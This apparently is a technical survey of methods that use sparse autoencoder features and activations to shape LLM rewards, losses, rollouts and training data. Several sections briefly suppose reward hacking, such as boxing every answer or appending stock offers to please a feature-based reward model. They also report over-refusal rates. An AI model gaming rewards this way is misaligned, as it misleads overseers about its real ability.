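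Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, used activations to replace the answer key. They sampled 1,000 responses to a grade-school problem and found that the final-token activations of the 913 correct ones lay close together, at an average distance of 0.25 from a common centre. The 34 incorrect ones were scattered at an average distance of 1.03. Their method, Latent-GRPO, turns this distance into a reward:

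1. Take the last-layer activation at the final token of each rollout in the group and scale it to length 1.
2. Average these vectors to get a centre μ, and scale it to length 1 too.
3. Compute each rollout's distance d_i from μ, and give it a weight proportional to exp(−d_i² / 2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the distances. Outliers get little weight.
4. Recompute μ as the weighted average, and repeat steps 3 and 4, typically five times in all.
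5. Set the reward to (d_max − d_i) / (d_max − d_min), so the rollout closest to the centre gets 1 and the furthest gets 0.
6. Calculate the advantages from these rewards as in GRPO.

On GSM8K, training three Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) with this reward gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.8 points higher than training them with a program that checked answers, and took about the same time. The headline speedup of more than two times is relative to having GPT-4o judge every response, at no more than two requests per second.

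The results on the harder MATH problems look even better, but their baseline is suspect. After training with the answer-checking program, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% and the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 55.6%, so something probably went wrong in the larger model's run. On five other benchmarks, after training on a mixture of reasoning data, the largest model gained 3.4 points over its starting point and the smallest lost 2.3.

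The obvious black-box substitute is a majority vote, which rewards every rollout that gives the group's most common answer. It needs no answer key or activations and would have worked on the example with 913 correct responses, but the main comparison leaves it out. Majority voting and Latent-GRPO both reward agreement, so both can reinforce a mistake that most rollouts share. Unlike a majority vote, Latent-GRPO gives a graded score, but this isn't always useful. If all the rollouts are correct, it still gives one a score of 1 and another a score of 0, and the difference may reflect only their wording.

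### Choosing rollouts by their gradients

Training can also leave out unhelpful rollouts. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, calculated how each rollout would change the model's weights and compared that with the change that good worked solutions would cause:

score = gradient from the rollout · average gradient from the worked solutions

The method, I-PPO, discards rollouts with negative scores because they push the model's parameters away from the worked solutions. It weights the remaining rollouts by their scores. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset in the main comparison, models trained with I-PPO answered correctly on a single attempt more often than those trained with PPO or GRPO. The gains over PPO ranged from 3.2 to 12.6 points.

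I-PPO uses gradients, which ordinary training also computes, rather than activations. It also doesn't depend on any finding about how the model reasons, so it is weak evidence that reasoning interpretability improves training. Part of its advantage may come from the worked solutions, which influence every update in I-PPO but not in PPO or GRPO. Curricula built from SAE features are also used to select mathematics data, but they are feature-level work.

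### What reinforcement learning changes

Other studies use interpretability tools to examine what training did. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors. Earlier work had shown that one such vector per layer can match full fine-tuning. The study trained one layer's vector at a time to see what the vectors do.

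In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half the accuracy gap between the original model and the fully trained one. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some output tokens more likely than others. It mainly made responses more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is about 75% of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full training.

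The first word can't explain all of the vectors' effects, because vectors at most other layers worked differently. The second-to-last-layer vector did better than the last-layer vector and favoured words that describe a procedure and symbols that begin a new line or a code comment. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. Still, the results suggest that much of this training makes the model use abilities it already has. In Qwen, the black-box substitute for the last-layer vector is a prompt, which recovers about three quarters of the vector's gain.

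Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed individual features during training. Separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one may have nothing to do with feature 500 in another. The team therefore trained one SAE on activations pooled from the original model and all its later checkpoints, then measured how each feature's average activation changed:

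drift of feature f = average activation after training − average activation before

In a short GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change was in about ten features. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and new steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

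The team then added the strengthened features' directions to the original model's activations. The table compares the result with the trained model. Strict accuracy is the share of responses that give the correct answer inside the prescribed tags, and the tag rate is the share that use those tags.

| | Strict accuracy (%) | Tag rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Original model with steering | 19.2 | 60.0 |
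| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 53.3 |

Lenient accuracy, which ignores the tags, changed much less in both cases. The short run had mainly taught the model to format its answers so the grading program could find them. But another 2,000 steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and by the end strict accuracy had caught up with it.

### Could scores alone have shown this?

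Strict accuracy more than tripled, and a developer who recorded only that metric might have concluded that the model had become better at mathematics. A second grading script would have revealed the formatting effect without an SAE, because strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and the tag rate are all computed from the model's text.

The team's other test of whether training added new abilities also uses only outputs. They took 29 problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. Wang, Yu and colleagues also used only outputs to find that about 87% of a model's most uncertain token positions stayed the same through reinforcement learning.

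The SAE identifies where the change happens, and the steering test shows that a few late-layer features are enough to produce the formatting effect. These findings help explain the model, but a developer deciding whether to continue training needs the difference between strict and lenient accuracy, which is easier to get. The same two scores would help in judging the new training methods, since a gain of a few points over GRPO could also come partly from better formatting.

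### When a reasoning feature detects a finished answer

If an SAE had a feature for good reasoning, a developer could reward the model for activating it. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026), Nagilla, Manta and colleagues looked for such features. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses from GRPO training. The selected features seemed to separate the two groups well, scoring 0.79 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation).

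The responses also differed in ways that have little to do with the quality of the reasoning:

| | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a boxed answer | 99% | 69% |
| Closes the reasoning section | 100% | 83% |
| Median length (words) | 1,211 | 453 |

A classifier using only these three properties separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70. One based on word frequencies reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out responses. The features may therefore mostly detect whether the response is complete. Complete responses get higher rewards, so a detector of completeness looks like a detector of good reasoning.

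The 0.79 is also inflated because the team selected features that separated the groups and then measured the separation on the same data. All 16,384 features together scored 0.005. An SAE trained on ordinary text, without the reward-selected responses, had no feature that passed the selection threshold.

The confound would become worse if a developer used such a feature as a reward. Suppose the feature only detects whether an answer is boxed. In the team's balanced data, 59% of responses with a box are in the high-reward group, compared with 3% of those without, so the feature looks informative. Reinforcement learning would soon teach the model to box every answer, right or wrong. The feature would then be active in every response and give no information about which ones were correct. A program that checks the final answer doesn't have this problem. A program that only looks for a box would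 give the same reward as the feature and wouldn't need an SAE.

Latent-GRPO could have a similar weakness. A rollout that hits the token limit mid-sentence ends on a different kind of token from a finished one, and this alone may put its final activation far from the centre. A fairer test of any internal reward would compare right and wrong responses to the same question, using only finished responses. Kirin's comparison of right and wrong answers to the same logic puzzle came close to this, and a simple word-frequency classifier did as well as the probe in that comparison.

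## How do sparse autoencoder features enter losses, rewards and rollouts?

A single feature for good reasoning is hard to find, and the SAE that Nagilla and colleagues trained mostly detected whether a response was complete. Features for narrower behaviors, such as writing in Chinese or repeating a phrase, are easier to identify. *Qwen-Scope* describes experiments in which the Qwen Team used such features in losses and rollouts to train its own models. Other groups have used SAE features to divide credit among the tokens of a rollout and to build a reward model.

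### Fine-tuning against language switching

Multilingual models occasionally switch to a language the user didn't ask for. For instance, a Qwen3 model answering in Thai may insert a few Chinese characters. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to prevent this because its examples show only correct responses. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a remedy based on SAE features, and *Qwen-Scope*, by an overlapping team, adopts it.

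The method first looks for features specific to the unwanted language L. The team ran text in many languages through the model and calculated, for every feature s,

ν_s = average activation on text in L − average activation on text in other languages

The features with the highest ν are the language features. In responses that switched to Chinese, the value of the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before the switch. Subtracting the Chinese feature's direction from the activation just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an English feature's direction made little difference.

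Fine-tuning then penalizes these features wherever the training text is in another language. The penalty uses the pre-activation f_s(x), which is the number the SAE's encoder computes before it replaces negative values with zero:

L_reduce = average over activations x from text in other languages of Σ_s max(0, f_s(x) − α_j)

total loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + λ L_reduce

The threshold α_j is the feature's average value in language j. Suppose the Chinese feature averages −2 in Thai text. A Thai token with a value of −0.5 then adds 1.5 to the sum, and one with −3 adds nothing. With a threshold of zero, neither token would add anything. The main experiments penalized the top two features in the last two layers.

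Deng and colleagues compared SASFT with two black-box methods. One applies GRPO after fine-tuning and rewards the share of words in the right language. The other adds a token penalty to the fine-tuning loss, equal to β times the total probability the model gives to tokens of the unwanted language. The table shows how often models switched to Chinese after training on about 210,000 examples, nearly half of them Chinese. Each rate comes from 27,568 responses to Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese prompts. The increment is measured against the better black-box method.

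| Model | Plain fine-tuning (%) | GRPO (%) | Token penalty (%) | SASFT (%) | Gross gain (points) | Increment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

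These increments are calculated from the rates because some published percentages don't match those rates. For GRPO on Qwen3-8B, for example, both papers report a 14% reduction, but the rates give 27%.

On Qwen3-8B, the increment of 0.04 points is about 11 responses out of 27,568, which could easily be chance. On Qwen3-1.7B, it is about 85 responses. The advantage doesn't simply disappear in larger models, since Gemma-2-9B has the largest increment in the table. SASFT had the lowest rate in 28 of the 30 comparisons, counting those for Russian, Korean and a smaller dataset. GRPO did better in the other two, Korean with Llama (0.37% against 0.46%) and Russian with Qwen3-8B (0.06% against 0.07%).

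The thresholds account for much of SASFT's advantage. With every threshold α_j set to zero, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese in 0.49% of responses, barely less than with the token penalty. The penalty seems weak because its push against a token is roughly proportional to the token's probability, so it hardly affects Chinese tokens whose total probability is 0.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning already pushes against wrong tokens in the same proportion. SASFT's push stays equally strong while the feature is above its usual level.

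A black-box penalty could imitate this by acting on the logarithm of the Chinese tokens' total probability whenever it exceeds its usual level in Thai text, but the comparison doesn't include one. Deng and colleagues describe a search for the best λ but not for the best β, so the increments may be too high.

General ability changed little. For Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the smaller Chinese dataset, using SASFT instead of plain fine-tuning lowered scores by 2.1 points on MMLU and 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, but raised them by 2.4 on programming problems.

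### Steering a rollout into repetition

Models also sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach the token limit. Reinforcement learning rarely corrects this because these loops seldom appear in the sampled rollouts. *Qwen-Scope* describes a way to produce the loops on purpose.

To find features related to repetition, the team collected responses that had fallen into loops and compared feature strength at each repeated token's first and last occurrences. Because the token is the same, a feature that is much stronger at the last occurrence probably reflects the repetition rather than the token itself. Strengthening these features caused repetition in normal responses, and suppressing them reduced it in looping ones.

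The same features are active when repetition is appropriate, as when a user asks the model to restate a question. Penalizing them with a loss like SASFT's could have damaged this ability, so the team changed the rollouts instead. For each question, the model writes the last rollout in the group with the repetition features strengthened and the others normally. Training treats the strengthened rollout like any other.

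Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, the 15 normal ones are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the steered one loops and receives 0. The steered rollout gets an advantage of about −3.87, and each of the others gets about +0.26. The update makes the looping text much less probable.

The team had first tried to steer the model towards better rollouts, but this failed for two reasons. Steering alone did not produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps. It could also make the text less fluent, and a model rewarded for such text may learn its unnatural patterns. Neither problem matters when steering is used to produce bad examples, because loops are easy to induce and the model learns to avoid the text.

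The team tested the method on three Qwen3 models and measured how often they looped on about 10,000 other prompts. With steered rollouts, looping fell sharply early in training and ended very low in all three models. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The table gives the difference between the two methods on general benchmarks, in points.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
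|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (grade-school maths in several languages) | +5.88 | +1.44 | +4.76 |
| Flores (translation) | +1.62 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | +0.94 | +1.12 | −0.32 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | −0.16 | −0.15 | +0.80 |
| LogiQA (logic) | −1.24 | 0.00 | +0.37 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.32 | −1.46 | −1.04 |

The gains on MGSM are large, but the average change across the other five benchmarks is close to zero, at +0.30, −0.01 and −0.04 points for the three models. Compared with the models before reinforcement learning, MGSM scores rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points and IFEval scores fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

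A looping answer never reaches its final number, so fewer loops could raise the MGSM score without any improvement in mathematics. Counting the loops among the MGSM answers would test this. The steered rollout may also help by giving the model something to learn from when all its normal rollouts are correct. The team trained with DAPO but, to keep training time predictable, switched off the step that leaves out such groups, so the model learned nothing from them in the ordinary run. Any failed rollout in such a group would have provided a signal, whether or not it looped.

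### Would repetitive text made without an SAE do as well?

*Qwen-Scope* compares the method only with ordinary reinforcement learning, so these results are gross gains, which include any improvement that a black-box method could also have produced. A simple black-box substitute would cut a normal rollout at some point and repeat the last paragraph until the token limit. The team could also have inserted the looping responses it had collected to find the features.

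*Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) provides the closest test. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once and tend to use repeated or very common words. Training the model to reject bad examples generated by rule greatly reduced both tendencies. The paper argues that these examples are safer than the model's own bad samples, which also contain sensible words that training would discourage. Steered rollouts could have the same problem.

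That result shows that rule-written examples can work, but it doesn't compare them with steered ones. Steering may have an advantage because it produces the whole path into a loop. A copied paragraph begins abruptly, so it may teach the model only how to leave a loop it has already entered. A fair comparison would train the same Qwen model with each kind of example.

Other black-box methods need no synthetic rollouts during reinforcement learning. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) pairs repetitive responses with repaired versions and trains models to prefer one or the other. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and lower the probability of tokens that would extend a repeated sequence. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) examines such penalties, including DRY. Until someone compares these methods with steered rollouts, we won't know how much steering adds.

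### Writing safety data for missing features

*Qwen-Scope* also uses features to write training data. The team looked for safety-related features that a sample of existing safety data never activated. A language model used each feature's description to write new requests with suitable responses, and the team kept only the requests that activated the intended feature. After fine-tuning on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 of these new ones, Qwen3-8B handled 77.75% of test requests properly, compared with 72.00% when the second 4,000 were instead safety examples written without target features. The gain came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests (20.5% against 36.0%), since slightly more harmful requests succeeded (24.0% against 20.0%).

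### Giving tokens credit by their features

SAE features can also help with credit assignment in GRPO. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, give a token more credit if similar tokens appear in correct rollouts:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for a question and mark each one correct or incorrect.
2. Pass every token's activation through an SAE to get its feature vector z.
3. Compare each token's z with those of all the tokens in another rollout, using cosine similarity. Average the similarities, giving the closest matches the most weight, and repeat for each of the other rollouts.
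4. Average the results over the correct rollouts to get s⁺ and over the incorrect ones to get s⁻. The token's score is S = ρ(s⁺ − s⁻), where ρ is 1 if half the rollouts are correct and smaller if the split is uneven.
5. Standardize the scores over the batch and add them to the usual advantage: new advantage = A + αŜ.

In one incorrect solution to a geometry problem, words such as "volume" and "pyramid" still got positive credit. In a correct solution to another problem, "we" got negative credit. The trained model doesn't need the SAE when it runs.

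The team tested SAEPO with GRPO and with GSPO, a GRPO variant that limits each update by the probability of the whole response. It also tested three competing ways to assign credit. KTAE is nearly a text-only version of SAEPO, since it compares how often each token occurs in correct and incorrect rollouts. The other two use token entropy or likelihoods. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Best alternative" is the best result without SAEPO, whether from a competing method or the plain algorithm.

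| Model and algorithm | Plain (%) | Best alternative (%) | SAEPO (%) | Gross gain (points) | Increment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 35.56 | 36.72 | 38.68 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSPO | 36.63 | 37.12 | 39.55 | 2.92 | 2.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 48.43 | 48.43 | 49.97 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSPO | 47.73 | 47.73 | 50.15 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GRPO | 35.29 | 38.75 | 41.92 | 6.63 | 3.17 |
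| OLMo-3-7B, GSPO | 41.71 | 41.71 | 43.07 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

SAEPO had the best average in every row. Its largest gain was on an OLMo model with GRPO, where plain GRPO did unusually badly. The same model scored more than six points higher with plain GSPO, and SAEPO added only 1.36 points to that. On two programming benchmarks, SAEPO's average gain over the plain algorithm ranged from 0.5 to 5.6 points. The largest gain was for Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which solved 22.8% of LeetCode problems instead of 11.0%, but slightly fewer LiveCodeBench problems.

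Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the SAE was necessary. When they compared raw activations instead of feature vectors, Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO averaged 36.53%, about one point above plain GRPO and 2.15 points below SAEPO. So the SAE seems to account for about two thirds of SAEPO's total gain over plain GRPO. But much of the gap between SAEPO and raw activations comes from one small contest set, AMC, where SAEPO's 8.4-point lead amounts to only about seven problems. Without AMC, its lead falls to 0.9 points.

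A separate experiment supports the scores more directly. The team had a language model change single steps in rollouts and recomputed the scores of the changed tokens. Introducing an error lowered the score by 0.58 standard deviations on average, while correcting one raised it by 0.16. The model's own success rate also fell from 74% to 17% when it continued from a step with a new error, and rose from 15% to 32% when it continued from a corrected step.

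The reason SAEPO works is less clear. It tends to give low scores to connectives and punctuation, whereas entropy selection and FlowTracer gained accuracy partly by favouring such tokens. These opposite patterns make it unlikely that any of the methods has simply found the tokens that matter.

### A reward model built from features

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model on people's preferences. They usually replace the output layer of a language model with one that gives a single score r, then train it on pairs of responses:

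loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the score a weighted sum of SAE features. Their model, SARM, keeps the lower half of a Llama model, applies an SAE to the activation at the response's last token, and calculates

r = Σ_i w_i z_i

Training adjusts the weights w_i and the lower layers but leaves the SAE fixed. A developer can then see which features raised or lowered a score. Features for harmful advice, for example, have negative weights. The developer can also change one preference directly. Scaling the weight of a safety feature raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and hardly changed other scores.

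The largest SARM has 4.3 billion parameters and scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge responses. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 71.8. The best competitor, with 27 billion parameters, scored 72.5.

SARM's 1.8-point lead over Skywork does not isolate the effect of the SAE, because Zhang and colleagues took their competitors' scores from the public leaderboard and did not train an ordinary reward model on the same half of Llama with the same settings. When they replaced the SAE with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. SARM's SAE learned only from the last token of each sentence. With an SAE trained in the usual way, on all tokens, the model scored 71.5, slightly below Skywork.

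The team also did not train a language model with SARM's rewards, so the results show that SARM is better at judging responses but don't show whether training with it would make a model more capable. A model trained this way might exploit the features. For example, GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but the feature was also active on a stock offer to answer further questions. A model could learn to end every response with such an offer, especially since SARM uses only the last token's activation.

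### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Much of the criticism of SAEs in 2025 and 2026 was that simpler tools do the same job. For example, Orgad, Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting often beats interpretability methods at steering. This criticism matters most for the steered rollouts, because prompting the model to repeat itself might produce equally useful bad examples.

A simpler white-box method could also replace the SAE in the Qwen experiments. To find the Chinese feature, Deng and colleagues subtracted average feature activations on other languages from those on Chinese. Doing the same with raw activations would give a Chinese direction without training an SAE, and wouldn't change the gain over black-box methods. SAEPO's comparison with raw activations is the most direct evidence here that an SAE can improve on them, though the advantage was small without AMC.

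It is also unclear whether the features are real parts of the model or depend on how the SAE was trained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched their features one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, yet the reconstructions were already nearly as good at 5 million. The paper also cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features, and a later study that found the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

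This instability should matter little for language switching. A developer with a new SAE can search again for a feature that separates Chinese from other languages, and needs only one. SAEPO doesn't depend on any particular feature recurring either, because it compares whole feature vectors. The problem is more serious for safety data, because an SAE with a different dictionary might give a different list of missing features. It also weakens SARM's explanations, because a second SAE might attribute the same score to different features.

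### Repair or general capability?

The Qwen Team's two training methods repair faults that developers had already noticed. With SASFT, Qwen3-8B switched to Chinese in three fewer responses per thousand, which makes it a better product but doesn't help it solve harder problems. The MGSM gains may reflect better problem-solving, but they could also come from removing loops. The failed attempt to steer towards good rollouts suggests why the methods might be limited to such repairs. Strengthening a feature can bring out a behaviour the model already has, such as repetition, but a correct solution depends on many steps that one direction can't specify.

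SAEPO is the main exception, because it raised average scores in mathematics and programming without targeting a known fault. Its gains of 1.4 to 3.2 points in mathematics are similar to FlowTracer's, although the two studies used different benchmarks and compared against different methods. The largest model in the SAEPO tests had 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the gains would also appear in much larger commercial models.

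## How do sparse autoencoder features choose, order and create training data?

Developers who train a model with reinforcement learning have to decide which problems to use, what order to use them in, and which to put in the same batch. Problems that the model always solves or always fails waste compute, and two near-identical problems mostly teach the same thing. Developers usually make these decisions with outside information, such as difficulty labels or the share of rollouts that succeed. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features for all three decisions.

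### SAERL step by step

Their method, SAERL, prepares the whole sequence of batches before training starts. The team applied it to DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems with solutions and difficulty labels. SAERL chooses problems using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and arranges them using Qwen3-1.7B, two small models that each have their own SAE.

1. Encode each problem. Qwen3-1.7B reads the problem and its solution, and the SAE turns each token's activation into features. The average and maximum of selected features, taken separately over the problem and the solution, give 960 numbers. The team adds 26 simple text statistics, such as length and the share of digits.
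2. Project the gradients. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B writes eight rollouts per problem. The gradient at each token shows how training would push the activation there. The team measures how far this push points along each feature's decoder direction, averages over tokens and rollouts, and keeps the sizes for 256 features. The resulting vector g_i describes how strongly training on problem i would act on each feature.
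3. Drop redundant problems, using the rule below.
4. Sort the remaining problems into ten clusters by their numbers from step 1.
5. Predict each problem's difficulty with a small regression model fitted to 3,000 difficulty labels. Order each cluster from easy to hard, and alternate between clusters so that difficulty rises throughout training.
6. Fill each batch of 128 from one cluster, then exchange eight of its problems with a batch of similar difficulty from another cluster.

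The selection rule in step 3 separates the strength of a problem's gradient from its direction:

M_i = ‖g_i‖, u_i = g_i / M_i

keep problem i if u_i · u_j < τ for every problem j already kept

The program goes through the problems from the largest M to the smallest. Suppose τ is 0.9 and three problems have strengths 5, 3 and 2. The program keeps the first. If the second's similarity to the first is 0.95, the program drops it, because a stronger problem already provides nearly the same signal. If the third's similarity to the first is 0.4, the program keeps it, even though it is weaker than the second.

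Problems that the small model always solves or never solves have a gradient of zero and drop out. The team puts the never-solved problems back because the model should eventually learn them. The final selection contained 44,510 problems, 43% of the set.

The exchange in step 6 is a compromise. Problems from one cluster produce similar gradients, so their average is not very noisy, but it may differ from what the wider dataset would teach. In a simplified model, the expected squared error of a batch's gradient is

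‖G − μ_c‖² + tr(Σ_c) / b

Here G is the gradient for the wider dataset at that stage, μ_c and tr(Σ_c) are the mean and total variance of the gradients in cluster c, and b is the batch size. Problems from another cluster can reduce the first term. Exchanging 8 of the 128 problems worked better than exchanging 0, 4, 16 or 32.

### The increment over difficulty labels

Jing and colleagues trained two models with GRPO for 900 steps and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Only three of the seven competing methods are black-box: plain GRPO, ordering problems by the dataset's difficulty labels, and AdaRFT, which estimates difficulty from how often rollouts succeed. Of the other four, LearnAlign and CROPI choose problems by their gradients, GAINRL orders them by the geometry of their hidden states, and IRDS selects them with SAE features.

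| Method | Uses internals | 1.5B: accuracy (%) | 1.5B: steps to target | 7B: accuracy (%) | 7B: steps to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no | 49.5 | 537 | 60.0 | 313 |
| Difficulty labels | no | 50.6 | 463 | 60.7 | 430 |
| AdaRFT | no | 50.1 | 523 | 60.3 | 323 |
| LearnAlign | yes | 49.9 | 517 | 61.0 | 363 |
| CROPI | yes | 50.0 | 590 | 60.5 | 510 |
| IRDS | yes | 50.1 | 500 | – | – |
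| GAINRL | yes | 49.5 | 640 | 61.4 | 250 |
| SAERL | yes | 52.6 | 310 | 61.9 | 223 |

SAERL's gross gain in accuracy is 3.1 points on the small model and 1.9 on the larger one. Its gains over difficulty labels, the best black-box method for accuracy, are 2.0 and 1.2 points. On the small model, SAERL reached the target accuracy in 227 fewer steps than GRPO (42% fewer) and 153 fewer than the difficulty-label curriculum (a third fewer). On the 7B model, SAERL needed 90 fewer steps than plain GRPO, while ordering by difficulty labels was slower than plain GRPO.

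The accuracy figures depend partly on how the team scored AIME 2024, a benchmark of only 30 problems. The main comparison counts an AIME problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, but averages the eight attempts on the other five benchmarks. SAERL solved two more AIME problems than GRPO, and this accounts for more than a third of the 3.1-point gain. When the team averaged the attempts on AIME too, the gain fell to 2.2 points and the reduction in steps fell to 30%. Without AIME, SAERL's lead over the difficulty labels is about 1.7 points.

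The comparison with difficulty labels is also uneven, because that curriculum only orders the problems, while SAERL also selects and batches them. The team tested the parts separately on the small model:

| Parts of SAERL in use | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordering only | 50.9 |
| Batching only | 49.8 |
| Ordering and batching | 52.5 |
| Selection only | 52.4 |
| All three | 52.6 |

Ordering by predicted difficulty did about as well as ordering by the dataset's own labels. The added gain therefore comes from selection, or from combining ordering with batching, and the main comparison doesn't include a black-box version of either. For selection, a developer could drop the problems that the small model always solves, which requires only the rewards, and then remove near-duplicates by comparing their text. For batching, they could use DeepMath's topic labels.

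An experiment with DAPO gives a partial check, because DAPO filters out uninformative problems during training using only rewards. On its own, DAPO reached 51.6%, about two thirds of the way from GRPO to SAERL. Adding SAERL to DAPO raised the score by 1.4 points, to 53.0%. DAPO required extra computation, since the team generated rollouts for 384 problems to fill each batch of 128, and it also differs from GRPO in ways other than filtering.

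The results for IRDS are a reason to expect smaller gains in independent tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, group SAE features into 256 clusters and look for problems that cover kinds of content the model often gets wrong. They also give each problem a weight for how much the model can learn from it. If s of its G rollouts are correct, the weight is

r = (s + 1)(G − s + 1) / ((G + 2)(G + 3))

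With eight rollouts, r is 0.23 when four are correct and 0.08 when none or all are. IRDS therefore gives less weight to the problems that SAERL deliberately puts back. In its developers' tests, IRDS beat the strongest competitor by 3.9 and 4.0 points on two Qwen3 models and by 0.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. In Jing and colleagues' test, it beat plain GRPO by only 0.6 points and did worse than the difficulty labels. The different models and problem set may explain the weaker result. However, TERMINATOR's results also fell sharply when another team tested it, and SAERL's figures come from its own developers.

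### What the preparation costs

SAERL used 32.6 GPU hours to choose the problems for the small model, compared with 61.7 for LearnAlign and 277.4 for CROPI, which recomputes its gradients throughout training. Encoding the full dataset for the curriculum took about one more GPU hour. Training the two SAEs took another 468 GPU hours, which these figures exclude. A developer could now avoid most of that compute by using public SAEs, such as those released with *Qwen-Scope*.

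To judge what SAERL adds, however, the relevant comparison is with ordering by difficulty labels, not with LearnAlign or CROPI. Ordering by labels takes a developer almost no extra work if the dataset already has them, and SAERL itself needs 3,000 such labels. The case for SAERL is stronger on unlabelled data, where AdaRFT would need 128 rollouts for every problem.

Even so, SAERL's preparation uses more rollouts than it saves on a small model. Eight rollouts for each of 103,000 problems make about 824,000, while the 227 training steps saved would have used only about 232,000. The preparation makes more sense if a developer reuses it. The team trained the 7B model on the same selection without first generating rollouts from that model, which would have taken much more compute.

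### Writing examples for missing features

Selection can't help when the useful examples don't exist. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used SAE features to find gaps in a dataset and write examples to fill them, much as the Qwen Team did for safety data. They measure the gaps by feature activation coverage:

coverage = task-relevant features active in the training data ÷ task-relevant features active in a reference dataset

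Their SAE reads a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini describes each feature from the ten passages that activate it most and judges whether it matters for the task. A feature counts as missing if it is active in the reference data but not in the training data. One missing feature in the toxicity task responds to questions about robbery and burglary.

For each missing feature, a language model first writes a few candidate examples from the feature's description. The team uses the SAE to select one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. The model then uses this pair as a demonstration to write more examples, and the team keeps only those that activate the feature. This two-step procedure covered 82% of the missing toxicity features, compared with 70% when the model used only the descriptions.

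The table compares the method with the strongest competing text-based or embedding-based method on three tasks. SynAlign makes its examples diverse by using embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. Magpie obtains examples by prompting a language model. For each task, every method produced the same number of examples.

| Task and measure | Strongest competitor | Competitor's score | Feature-guided score | Increment (points) |
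|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests (area under the precision-recall curve) | SynAlign | 58.8 | 62.6 | 3.8 |
| Reward modelling (accuracy) | Magpie | 72.8 | 76.2 | 3.5 |
| Following instructions (length-adjusted win rate) | SynAlign | 11.3 | 20.3 | 9.0 |

The improvement on toxicity may be due to chance, because both methods' scores varied by about four points between runs. The effect on instruction following is much larger. With 2,000 examples, the model's unadjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 21.3%, similar to the published result for a model trained on 300,000 Magpie examples.

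Much of the advantage could come from knowing what the reference data contain. A language model could read samples from both datasets, list the topics that the training data lack, and write examples about them. This black-box method needs no SAE, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

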